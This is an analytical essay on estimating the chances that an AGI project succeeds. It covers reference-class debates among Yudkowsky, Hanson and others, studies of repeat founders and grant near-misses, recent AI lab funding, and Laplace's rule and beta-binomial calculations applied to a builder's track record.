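Other curriculum teams are an obvious comparison for a curriculum team, but someone has to invent a class like "predictions of a transformed world", and people have long argued about whether such classes are any use.

The debate over which past cases to compare started on a mailing list in October 2005, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, were discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's work on the outside view. Yudkowsky said that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson suggested using cases in which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. He proposed counting how often such events happened and how long they took, then adjusting for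 other features of the predictions.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that this couldn't be done. He thought Hanson had a good idea of what he would find in the class when he chose it. He asked why one shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. No list existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged, and would tend to remember the cases that supported the conclusion. Yudkowsky wanted a paper or an expert who could say what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". He declined to list the features of a good class because people would then argue about each item on the list.

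In reply, Hanson (2005) pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such standard and had warned against treating one's own problem as unique. He thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement. He compared this to the way simple linear models often beat sophisticated human judgement.

That comparison helps Hanson less than it seems to, because statistical models have usually beaten experts on tasks with many similar cases and known results, which is close to what Yudkowsky was demanding. But Yudkowsky's standard is too strict to use in practice. If we reject every class whose membership is arguable, we have to judge most new projects on their details alone, which people do badly even when they know better, as Fox did.

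Yudkowsky didn't claim that the inside view could predict when AI would arrive either. He said that anybody who tried to put a number on the date was "screwed". A builder who uses his argument to dismiss other people's failures because nothing in history is comparable to their project should also give up their own deadline, such as 2027.

### Reference class tennis

The argument resumed on the rationality forum LessWrong in November 2009, when a member called taw posted *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. Taw recommended comparing disputed claims with similar ones whose outcomes we know, but admitted that choosing the class was "not straightforward". Climate scientists look very credible if we class them with mainstream scientists, but somebody who managed to put them in a less reliable class would judge the same findings differently.

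In a later post, taw was much more confident, arguing that the singularity deserved a very low probability because beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil, had a success rate of 0 percent. In the same post, taw invited readers to find a reference class that made the singularity likely, but doubted they could.

One reader put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had also never come true. Others pointed out that farming and the Industrial Revolution had each created a new world. These examples show that the world changes, but taw's claim was about how often people who expected a great change were right, and a list of changes can't show that. However, taw hadn't counted anything either. The zero success rate came from memory. It also covered a class broad enough to include religious prophecies, and a prophet with no mechanism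 in mind isn't closely comparable to an engineer with a prototype.

A few readers defended taw's general approach with better examples. People had repeatedly believed that a shortage of coal, food or oil was about to halt economic growth, or that one political party had won power permanently. Anybody who ignored the details and looked at earlier decades would have made better forecasts. Another reader objected that these examples were cherry-picked, because in all of them things turned out as they had before. The same method would have done poorly with nuclear weapons or the internet.

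Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Hanson had compared advanced AI with the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. He extrapolated that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to pick comparisons, he would pick the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. These would suggest an even more radical break. The predictions from taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky for the same event therefore ranged from no change at all to a change as big as the origin of life. Whatever happened, one of them could claim afterwards that it had obviously belonged to his class.

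Yudkowsky also asked what the experiments in favour of the outside view had shown. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished such work. In another, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

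He accepted these results, and compared the forecasts to predicting the next ball from a barrel that had already produced many similar balls. A student writing a new essay is doing much the same thing as last time, with the same habits. If the student insists this time will be different, we can offer a bet. But he thought that building a self-improving AI was like drawing from a barrel nobody had drawn from before.

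A missed deadline counts more against a builder's next deadline than against the project's design, partly because one builder's successive deadlines are closely comparable, whereas earlier AGI projects used different methods and computers. There are no past cases to compare with predictions about what happens after AGI transforms the world.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the argument, since he had kept debating the subject long after making his growth estimate. He also thought the inside and outside views differed only in degree, depending on how familiar and well tested their categories were. Yudkowsky relied on categories such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson wanted to know how well other people had done when they reasoned with those categories. Yudkowsky suggested instead writing down the events behind a comparison without their labels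 and asking how much they reveal about the new case.

Without the label "failed AGI projects," Goertzel's earlier work is mostly software that was too slow or had only handled toy problems. This is a good reason to ask whether Hyperon runs fast enough on realistic tasks, but it is weaker evidence of what Hyperon will do if it does run fast enough.

### Dropping the term

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving up the term "outside view" because people were using it for so many different things. Two years earlier he had urged people to take the outside view far more often. Since then he had heard the term applied to extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people called the outside view and his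 list for the inside view. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo complained that the other uses of the term "outside view" had a reputation they hadn't earned. Researchers had found that reference classes could improve forecasts in some circumstances, but this didn't show that judging a claim by how weird it feels could. He didn't object to reference classes themselves, and cited Tom Davidson's use of four of them, with data, as a case where the term meant something. He wanted people to name their method. He also quoted someone who argued that we had to rely on the outside view because nobody had ever seen an AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the method would work much better if we had seen several.

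Yudkowsky predicted in reply that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". He proposed the rule that you are drawing an analogy if the new case differs from your examples more than they differ from one another. Another reader answered that the distinction isn't so clear, since it takes some judgement even to say that this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. That seems right, but the rule can still catch bad comparisons, though not when the examples differ as much as the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the moon landing, because almost any large project would pass.

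A third reader agreed that people sometimes trusted a particular outside view too much, but worried that without it they might reason even worse from the details. This reader preferred a smaller change, saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That is a good habit for anyone discussing an AGI project. "The outside view is that this will fail" sounds like a settled result, while "on one outside view, this will fail" naturally prompts listeners to ask which class of projects the speaker used and what the others suggest.

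### FinalState

In 2012 a LessWrong user called FinalState claimed to be in the final stages of building an AGI. Readers discussed the claim under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of Yudkowsky's organisation by Karnofsky, a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Nobody seemed to know who FinalState was, and readers disagreed about whether the claim was a joke.

One reader estimated a 2 percent chance that FinalState would finish within a year, reasoning that all earlier projects that had reached their "final stages" had failed. Groups had run the most credible of those projects, while FinalState seemed to be working alone. Another reader asked why FinalState belonged in such a promising class. This reader conservatively guessed that similar attempts included tens of academic programmes, doctoral theses and businesses, along with hundreds of hobby and student projects,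 and that none had succeeded.

The reply was that most of the academic projects had attempted only narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. But the person replying then reread FinalState's post and realized they had mistakenly taken a mention of an "academic network" to mean that a university was supporting the work. It now sounded like a home project, so the estimate had to fall by two or three orders of magnitude, from 2 percent to somewhere between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000.

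Yudkowsky thought that even two percent was too high for a "random guy on the Internet", by perhaps five orders of magnitude, which would make the chance about one in five million. Two percent was the sort of chance he would have given Eurisko, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, of destroying the world, back when nobody else had tried to build anything self-improving.

So a misread phrase and a different opinion of amateurs each changed the answer by a factor of at least 100. Counting past failures couldn't settle which figure was right. If there had been 500 similar projects, each with a one in 5,000 chance of success, all 500 would fail about 90 percent of the time. With a one in five million chance, all would fail 99.99 percent of the time. Five hundred failures are therefore a good reason to reject 2 percent, but almost no reason to prefer one in five million to one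 in 5,000. The readers who gave lower figures were relying on their general view of lone builders. They may well have been right, but they hadn't counted anything that could support that view.

Even the phrase "random person" was ambiguous. One participant put the chance that a random person on the internet would build AGI in the next decade at no more than one in ten billion. Another at first took this to mean the chance that *some* strange person on the internet would do it. If 1,000 lone builders each have a one in five million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 5,000. A funder deciding whether to back FinalState needs the chance for that one builder, while a regulator worried about amateurs needs the chance that any of them succeeds.

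People could at least check whether FinalState had a university's support. Roth and Tolbert give a more serious example of someone failing to check. The historian John Hope Franklin belonged to a Washington club where most of the attendants, but few of the members, were black. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have avoided the mistake by checking whether he wore one. Someone who dismisses every unknown AGI builder as a crank may also be relying on the most noticeable feature when a more informative one is available, such as whether the builder has a working prototype.

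### Using several classes

Kahneman told Walker that he was no longer the expert on choosing a reference class, but he thought Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher on large projects, would advise picking several classes and looking at the statistics for each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. Kahneman added that the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's experiments often work this way, though their success is with fairly short-term questions. He thought people predicted the distant future so badly that it was hardly worth discussing.

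Before looking up any results, a forecaster should write down which projects belong in each class and what counts as success, as with the builder's own goals. It helps to use a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, because Yudkowsky objected partly to forecasters choosing what goes in. The 70 AGI projects active in 2017 are a reasonable starting point, since a forecaster who includes them all can't pick out only the failures. But projects like Webmind had already closed by then, so earlier years would need a second list.

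Anyone who knows the field already has some idea of how each class turned out, which can bias their choice. One remedy is for a supporter and a sceptic to nominate two classes each and agree to keep all four. They should drop a class later only for a reason they would have accepted if its success rate had been the opposite. Hanson made the related point in 2005 that leaving out cases biases the result if you do it because you know which way they will move it.

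It's better to report each class's success rate than a single average. Suppose the four classes give rates of 0, 1, 4 and 20 percent. The average is about 6 percent, but it's more useful to report that three classes give 4 percent or less, and that the 20 percent comes from comparing the project with those of rich companies. A reader who knows that the builder has little money could then ignore the highest figure.

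Similar success rates across classes can also be misleading, because the classes may contain the same projects. Webmind, for example, was a startup, an AGI project, an ambitious technology and one of Goertzel's own attempts. If Webmind and a few projects like it make up much of all four classes, four low success rates are hardly better evidence than one. The forecaster should count the distinct projects across the classes before treating their agreement as added evidence.

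When the classes give different figures, it helps to find the feature that separates them. Sometimes it is a fact somebody can check, like FinalState's supposed university. Sometimes the classes concern different claims, such as a startup's survival and the success of its design, and each figure should be used only for its own claim. The hardest disagreements are about causes, like Venn's choice between a man's lungs and his birthplace, and counting the same few AGI projects again won't settle those. If a supporter and a sceptic disagree about how much a builder's earlier failures matter, they need evidence from a field where many people have failed, tried again and had time to finish. Founders who start several companies are an obvious source.

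## What past success and failure predict where outcomes have been measured

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, tracked 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies funded by venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. Only 708 of the founders started more than one company in the sample.

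The table gives the estimated success rates after allowing for differences in industry, year, location and stage of development.

| Founder's record | Per founder | Per company | Company with a more experienced investor | Company with a less experienced investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

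In the per-founder figures, an earlier success raised the chance by about nine percentage points over a first attempt, while an earlier failure made almost no difference. (Other figures are also in circulation. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, one of the same team, gives 18 percent for first-timers and 20 percent for founders who had failed.)

Failure may still matter, because the sample contains only founders who found backers, and failed founders found them less often. About 12 percent of founders whose first company succeeded appear again with another, compared with about 7 percent of those whose first company failed, as calculated from the published counts. A failed founder who persuades investors to try again probably has something else in their favour, such as a better idea. If so, the failure was still a bad sign, but the better idea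 made up for it. The table fits this explanation, since failed founders did much better with experienced investors, though those investors may also have helped them more.

Gompers and colleagues checked whether successful founders looked better only because investors knew more about them. The advantage remained among founders who started their next company within three years, before investors had much time to learn about them. But this check doesn't test whether past failure is as harmless as it appears.

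Timing was part of what carried over. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again, and their later companies also outperformed competitors. The researchers think a good record helps cause the next success by attracting engineers, customers and money.

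### Other studies of founders

Past failure looks like a worse sign among ordinary businesses, where no venture capitalist has picked which founders get another chance. *If You Don't Succeed, Should You Try Again?* (Gottschalk, Greene and colleagues, 2014) used data on 8,400 new German firms and found that those run by previously failed founders were less likely to survive. *A Second Chance for Failed Entrepreneurs* (Gottschalk and Müller, 2022) found the same even after controlling for founders' willingness to take on risky projects. It suggests that founders who fail tend to have less talent to begin with, which would outweigh whatever they learned from failing.

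Results differ in other samples. *Serial Entrepreneurship* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 2016) found that among shops and service businesses that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011, owners with earlier experience kept their next business going longer. *Serial Entrepreneurs and Venture Survival* (2013) found that in American semiconductor companies with venture capital, repeat founders did better than novices, and this held for founders who had failed before as well as those who had succeeded. Yang, Lehman and Wan (2025) analysed 10,795 campaigns by 3,978 repeat founders on Kickstarter, where the public pays for projects in advance. On average, an earlier success hurt the next campaign, though less so when the two projects were related.

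These studies measured different outcomes, and none measured whether a technology did what its founder had promised. A shop can survive for ten years without ever being a candidate for a stock market listing, and a Kickstarter campaign can raise plenty of money for a product that never works. The German results are a good reason not to treat failure as harmless, and the Kickstarter results are a reason to ask how closely an earlier success resembles the new project.

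Musk's career shows why the type of record matters. He is the main example in Walsh (2019), a Stanford article on research that found repeat founders' companies ahead in sales and productivity. Musk made $22 million from his first company and $165 million from the merged business that became PayPal, then went on to SpaceX and Tesla. Given that record, we should expect xAI to do better as a business than a typical startup. But his business success doesn't offset his poor record of predicting when AI will reach a given level.

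### Repeated failure

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied repeated failure using 776,721 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), records of 58,111 startups, and records of 170,350 terrorist attacks by 3,178 organisations. They counted an application as a success if it won the grant, a startup if it went public or was sold for a high price within five years of its first investment, and an attack if it killed at least one person.

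The last failure before a success was generally better than the first, judging by reviewers' scores, the amount invested or the number of people wounded. That improvement would not be expected if each attempt were an independent gamble. But long losing streaks were more common than chance alone would produce, and they should be rare if people simply learned from every failure. The researchers therefore built a model somewhere between chance and learning.

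In the model, an attempt consists of many parts, as a grant application has a budget, a biography and some preliminary data. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. When people make a new attempt, they look at each part in turn and find the best version from their last k attempts. They can reuse that version, or write a new one and get a random score. If the best version scores x, the chance that they replace it is

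(1 − x)^α

so they are less likely to replace a good version than a bad one. A larger α means that they leave good work alone more often.

If k is zero, people remember nothing and each attempt starts from scratch. If k is unlimited, each attempt tends to be better than the last and takes less time, because more of it is already good enough to reuse. The change between these extremes is abrupt and happens at k = 1/α. People improve a little and then stagnate if k is below that threshold, but keep improving if it is above.

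For example, suppose α is 0.5, so the threshold is 2, and somebody has written a part that scores 0.99. They will replace it in about one attempt in ten, since 0.01 to the power of 0.5 is 0.1, and the replacement will almost always be worse. If they look back only one attempt, they lose the good version the first time they replace it, after about ten attempts. If they look back three attempts, they lose it only after replacing it three times in a row, which takes over a thousand attempts on average. Good parts then last long enough to accumulate. Looking back further than three attempts wouldn't improve the long-run rate of progress.

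Two people with similar habits can therefore end up with very different outcomes if one is just above the threshold and the other just below it. In the model, people who stagnate do more work than those who don't, because they keep rewriting things that were already good.

Yin and colleagues compared people and groups who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then made no attempt for at least five years. Both had failed about equally often, and their first attempts were about equally good. But those who eventually succeeded made their attempts closer and closer together, a difference already visible at the second step. They also improved between their first and second attempts, while the others didn't.

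Some of this evidence is weak. The improvement among grant applicants has a p-value of 0.093, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about nine times in a hundred. The tests also support the explanation about reuse only indirectly, because they rely mainly on the timing and quality of attempts. For example, people might speed up because they have more money or slow down because they are losing interest.

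The model is hard to apply to Goertzel. OpenCog reused Novamente's code, but Hyperon is mostly a rewrite, and in the model too much rewriting keeps people stuck. However, a rewrite can also remove a bad foundation, and an outsider can't tell from the rewrite alone which has happened. Goertzel has also had far too few projects to show a trend in the gaps between them. It would be more useful to run Hyperon and OpenCog on the same tasks and see whether the new system does better. AGI builders rarely give their own attempts comparable scores like the ones grant applicants receive each time.

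If people who succeed and people who give up have failed equally often, then we learn less about a builder from knowing that this is their fourth try than from knowing what changed between the third and the fourth. The number of tries may still be evidence of how hard the goal is.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Some people argue that failure makes a builder stronger. The best-known evidence is Wang, Jones and Wang's *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), which compared 623 junior scientists who had narrowly missed an NIH grant with 561 who had narrowly won one. The two groups had been almost identical beforehand, so luck probably decided who got the grants, which averaged $1.3 million over five years.

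Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by scientists who had narrowly missed out were among the most cited 5 percent in their field, against 13.3 percent for those who had won. But narrowly missing out raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the rest would look better even if failure had taught nobody anything. To test for this, the researchers removed enough of the least successful winners to make the dropout rates equal. The scientists who had narrowly missed out still did better.

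*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a larger study released in June 2025, casts doubt on this. It covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near misses who later applied again showed the same advantage, but it disappeared when the analysis also included the scientists who hadn't reapplied.

Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and half of each group do excellent work. Sixty winners reapply regardless of how their work has gone, so 30 of them do excellent work. Fifty near misses reapply, and all of them do excellent work because the others have given up. Among people who reapply, the near misses look twice as good, although failure improved nobody. Removing the ten worst winners doesn't solve the problem, since it only raises the share of winners who do excellent work from 50 to 60 percent.

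One of the study's reviewers noted that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders. Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) nevertheless reported that near-miss researchers deserved encouragement because their work is often cited more. The original paper by Wang and colleagues also claimed less than its popular reputation suggests. They wrote that they couldn't yet say how far the finding applied beyond near misses, so it may not apply to a builder who missed an AGI deadline by several years.

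The same replication tested whether early success leads to later success. Of scientists who won early funding, 26 percent won later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who hadn't. Among applicants close to the cut-off, who were much more alike, the figures were 20 percent for early winners and 18 percent for the others. So most of the gap came from differences between the scientists rather than from the first grant. The grant's effect came mainly from winners applying more often, and there was little sign that reviewers favoured them.

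An AGI builder who returns after a failure resembles an applicant who narrowly misses and reapplies. We notice the builders who come back with a new plan, and they are probably more determined or more capable than those who quit, but that doesn't mean failing improved them.

### When a career's best work appears

A builder in their fifties may still have their best work ahead of them, if physicists' careers are a guide. For their 2016 paper *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists whose careers had lasted at least 20 years. They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists tend to publish their best work in the first 20 years, but the researchers attribute that to the number of papers they write in those years.

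One model of scientific careers explains a paper's impact as Q × p, where p is the luck of choosing a good project and Q is the scientist's ability to make something of it. Q differed a lot between scientists but stayed fairly constant over each career. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 would need to write about 100 papers for the most cited to get 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 could expect the most cited of 100 papers to get 250. Trying more often therefore helps, but it helps people with a low Q much less.

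*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reported consistent results in creative fields. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether Q measures talent, arguing that a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy one another's references could also explain why some people have many hits. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) focuses on how a person's impact changes within a career, which a constant Q leaves out.

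If the order of someone's work is random, their fourth project has a one in four chance of being their best so far. But if an AGI builder's first three projects fell far short, the fourth has to be much better than all of them to succeed. The order isn't random, though, because the builder's fourth attempt uses far better computers than the first. This is the main reason a late success is more plausible for Goertzel than we would expect from his early results alone.

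It's also difficult to estimate a builder's Q. Sinatra and colleagues needed about 20 papers to get the error below 10 percent. Nobody makes 20 serious attempts at AGI, and three or four are too few to separate ability from luck.

### How much of this applies to AGI

People who argue about AGI projects use startup statistics, as Shulman has. Founders who had succeeded before were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as first-timers, but there is no good reason to think that this ratio stays the same when success is much rarer, as it would be for AGI. If it did, and a first-timer had a 1 percent chance of building AGI, a proven founder would have a 1.4 percent chance.

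A study of companies going public, which about a quarter of them did, could badly underestimate how much a great record improves an AGI project's chances. In a model like the one Sinatra and colleagues fitted to their physicists, the same difference in ability matters much more for extreme results. From their figures, one can calculate that a paper by somebody with a Q of 10 has about an 83 percent chance of getting 10 citations, against 11 percent for somebody with a Q of 1.2, a ratio of about eight. For 200 citations, the chances are about 1.6 percent and 0.0007 percent, a ratio of over 2,000.

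It could also be smaller. The calculation assumes that the same ability produces ordinary and extreme successes, and that everybody has the same access to good projects. If AGI depends mostly on an idea nobody has had yet, or on who can afford the most computing power, a record of well-cited papers may have little predictive value. We can't check, because no builder has made AGI and then tried again.

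All the large samples also leave out people who dropped out early. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their physicists had already survived many rounds of selection. An AGI builder who is still working after 25 years has sometimes survived only by not giving up. A builder with private funds can continue indefinitely without results, whereas a physicist would lose their job.

The direction of these findings is more useful than their size. A relevant success should raise the estimate of the project's chances. A failure should usually lower it somewhat, unless the builder has since convinced knowledgeable people who had a real chance to say no.

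### Paying for the founders' past

Investors are putting very large sums into new AI laboratories because of what the founders did elsewhere. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to build AI for problems in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round (*Our Seed Round*, 2026). It had 43 staff, three of whom had won a leading computing prize.

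Mirendil, another new laboratory, launched in June 2026 with $200 million at a valuation of around $1 billion. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had helped lead a research team at Google DeepMind. Five months after its launch, Mirendil raised another $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a laboratory that had raised $1 billion in nine months and reached a valuation of $6 billion without a product to sell.

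The studies of founders give these investors some support, since earlier success predicts later success and these founders' achievements were in the same field. Google invested in Mirendil, and its parent company Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop. That is slightly better evidence than a stranger's investment, because Google had seen some of the founders at work. Gompers and colleagues found that companies did better when an investor had also backed the founder's previous one. But Google might also have invested to stay close to former employees or a possible rival. And the founders made their names with Google's computers and colleagues, so Google deserves part of the credit for their record.

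A company's valuation depends on the size of the possible payoff as well as its probability, so it doesn't tell us the probability of AGI. Leaving aside how long investors must wait, $6 billion is a fair price for a 60 percent chance of a company worth $10 billion, or a 6 percent chance of one worth $100 billion. A company could reach either value by selling useful software. If owning the first AGI were worth $10 trillion, a price of $6 billion would be consistent with at most a 0.06 percent chance of it, and less if the company could also make money in other ways.

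Funding also changes a project's chances of success, which it is supposed to reflect. Dean says that Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications within a day of launching and already runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations. An unknown builder with an equally good design does not get that many applicants or that much computing power.

Selective funding will make it hard to learn from how AGI laboratories turn out. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes the same problem with research grants. Funders score every application but see results only from the ones they pay for, which in one study it cites were 227 out of 2,063. If AGI takes a billion dollars and only famous founders can raise that much, every success will come from a famous founder. Anyone who later counts the successes will find that reputation predicted them perfectly, even if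 unknown builders' designs were just as good.

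## Calculating a probability from base rates and a personal record

The next AGI project has some chance of success even if no earlier one has succeeded and the base rate is therefore zero, since every technology had a success rate of zero until somebody built it. A forecaster therefore needs to derive a small but positive probability from a record of failures, then adjust it for the person running the project.

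### When nobody has succeeded yet

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what somebody should expect if all they knew about the universe was that the sun had risen every day so far. Simple counting would make tomorrow's sunrise certain, even after only two days. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, it gives

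chance that the next trial succeeds = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, so each failure makes high values of p less likely. The new estimate is the average of p weighted by (1 − p)^n, which is the integral of p(1 − p)^n divided by the integral of (1 − p)^n, both from 0 to 1. The result is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) divided by 1/(n + 1), which is 1/(n + 2).

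The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 active AGI projects in 2020. If all 72 had ended in failure, Laplace's rule would give the next project a 1/74 chance of success, or about 1.4 percent.

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If every project has the same chance p of success, n straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time when p is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For 72 failures, the limit is 3/72, or about 4 percent. Similarly, if none of the 300 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 100, but it could be one in 200 or one in a million.

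A sceptic who quotes Laplace's 1.4 percent should also know that, under the same assumptions, the chance that the next m projects all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another 72 projects that is 73/145, so there is about an even chance that at least one of them succeeds.

### Projects that are still running

Using 72 in either formula treats projects that were still running as failures. GCRI listed these projects because they were active, meaning they had some visible update between 2018 and 2020, even a blog post. A few may have closed, since a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 would still be on the list, but most were still at work, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Those still running are censored cases, because their final outcomes were not yet known.

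We could use only the projects that ended. Of the 70 that were active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020 without building an AGI. Laplace's rule then gives 1/15, or 6.7 percent, and the upper limit rises to about 21 percent. (The shortcut gives 3/13, or 23 percent, but it is less accurate for small numbers.) The estimate is almost five times as high as before only because we have 13 results instead of 72, which gives Laplace's optimistic starting assumption more influence.

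Even those 13 weren't all failed designs. Microsoft bought a company called Maluuba and dissolved it, and the leaders of a university project called SNePS retired. For most of the others, GCRI knew only that they seemed inactive.

Leaving out the unfinished projects also biases the estimate. If AGI takes 20 years to build, any project that closes after three years has failed, while any that will eventually succeed are still running and don't appear in the figures. A better method is to count years of work. The 57 projects that continued from 2017 to 2020 put in about 171 project-years without producing AGI. By the rule of three, the chance of success is probably below 3/171, or 1.8 percent, per project per year. Over 20 years, that allows a chance of up to about 30 percent. This limit is weak, and the method assumes that a project is as likely to succeed in its third year as in its twentieth,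 but it includes the unfinished projects without guessing how they will end.

The number of projects also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. GCRI's first survey found 45 projects active in 2017. After searching Crunchbase, a database of startups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, GCRI raised the figure for that year to 70. Treating them all as failures would lower Laplace's estimate from 2.1 to 1.4 percent, purely because of the wider search. GCRI also left out many projects whose developers said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it. FinalState might well have been one of these. Adding every such project would lower the estimate further and make it even less relevant to a large laboratory.

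The projects also aren't independent. Goertzel led two of the 72, OpenCog and SingularityNET, and GCRI notes that SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy. If that strategy can't produce AGI, the two failures count as one piece of evidence.

For these reasons, it is better to give the range from 1.4 to 6.7 percent, and say which projects each end is based on, than to quote 1.4 percent alone.

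### Adding the builder's own record

A builder's record is usually much shorter than a list of other people's projects, so a forecaster needs to combine the two. Laplace's trick of adding imaginary cases works here too, if we choose the cases to match the reference class. Suppose we add a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, with a/(a + b) equal to the class average. If the builder has met k of n finished goals, then

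estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial estimate because it uses a beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies from one builder to another. Laplace's rule is the special case in which a and b are both 1.

The total, a + b, depends on how much builders differ. Suppose that builders in some class meet 10 percent of their goals on average, and that this builder has missed five out of five. (The 10 percent is an invented figure for a difficult goal, not an estimate of anybody's chance of building AGI.)

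| a + b | What it assumes about builders | Calculation | Estimate after five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A few succeed often, most almost never | 0.2/7 | 2.9% |
| 10 | They differ moderately | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 100 | Nearly all succeed between 4% and 16% of the time | 10/105 | 9.5% |

Five misses are weak evidence about this builder if all builders have roughly the same chance, because the misses are then mostly bad luck. If builders differ a lot, five misses suggest that this one is among the many who almost never succeed. People who disagree about whether a bad record matters may do so because they disagree about how much builders vary.

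We can estimate a + b where people have made repeated attempts. In this model, somebody who succeeded last time has a chance of (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), and somebody who failed has a chance of a/(a + b + 1), so the gap between them is 1/(a + b + 1). Among the venture-backed founders studied by Gompers and colleagues, the gap was 8.5 percentage points, which makes a + b about 11, close to the middle row of the table. But the failed founders in that sample had all persuaded somebody to fund them again, so founders in general probably differ more from one another, and the right total is probably lower. AGI builders may differ by more or less than founders do, but the estimate of 11 is at least based on some data.

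The formula is really a weighted average of the class and the record, in which the record has a weight of n/(a + b + n). With a total of 11, five finished goals get 31 percent of the weight, and a builder would need 11 finished goals before the record counted as much as the class. (The class should leave out the builder's own projects, or they will count twice.)

How to count Goertzel's projects matters much only if builders differ widely. With a class average of 10 percent and a total of 10, a critic who counts three failures gets 7.7 percent, and a supporter who counts one unfinished attempt gets 10 percent. With a total of 2, which represents wider differences among builders, the critic's figure falls to 4 percent.

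### Easy goals and hard goals

The beta-binomial formula treats every goal as equally difficult, which is a serious flaw when one goal is a programming language and another is a superhuman mind. Bayes' rule lets us take difficulty into account. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

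Suppose that a builder has missed three goals, and that 10 percent of builders are "able", meaning that they meet such goals 60 percent of the time, while the others meet them 20 percent of the time. Able builders then miss 40 percent of these goals and the others miss 80 percent, so each miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half. Three misses multiply the odds that the builder is able by one eighth, from 1:9 to 1:72, which lowers the probability from 10 percent to 1.4 percent.

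Now suppose the three goals were so hard that able builders meet each one 2 percent of the time and others 0.1 percent. Because nearly everybody misses, each miss has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98/0.999, or 0.981. After three misses, the chance that the builder is able is 9.5 percent, close to its starting value.

| Success rate for able builders and others | After three misses | After one success instead |
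|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 2% and 0.1% | 9.5% | 69% |

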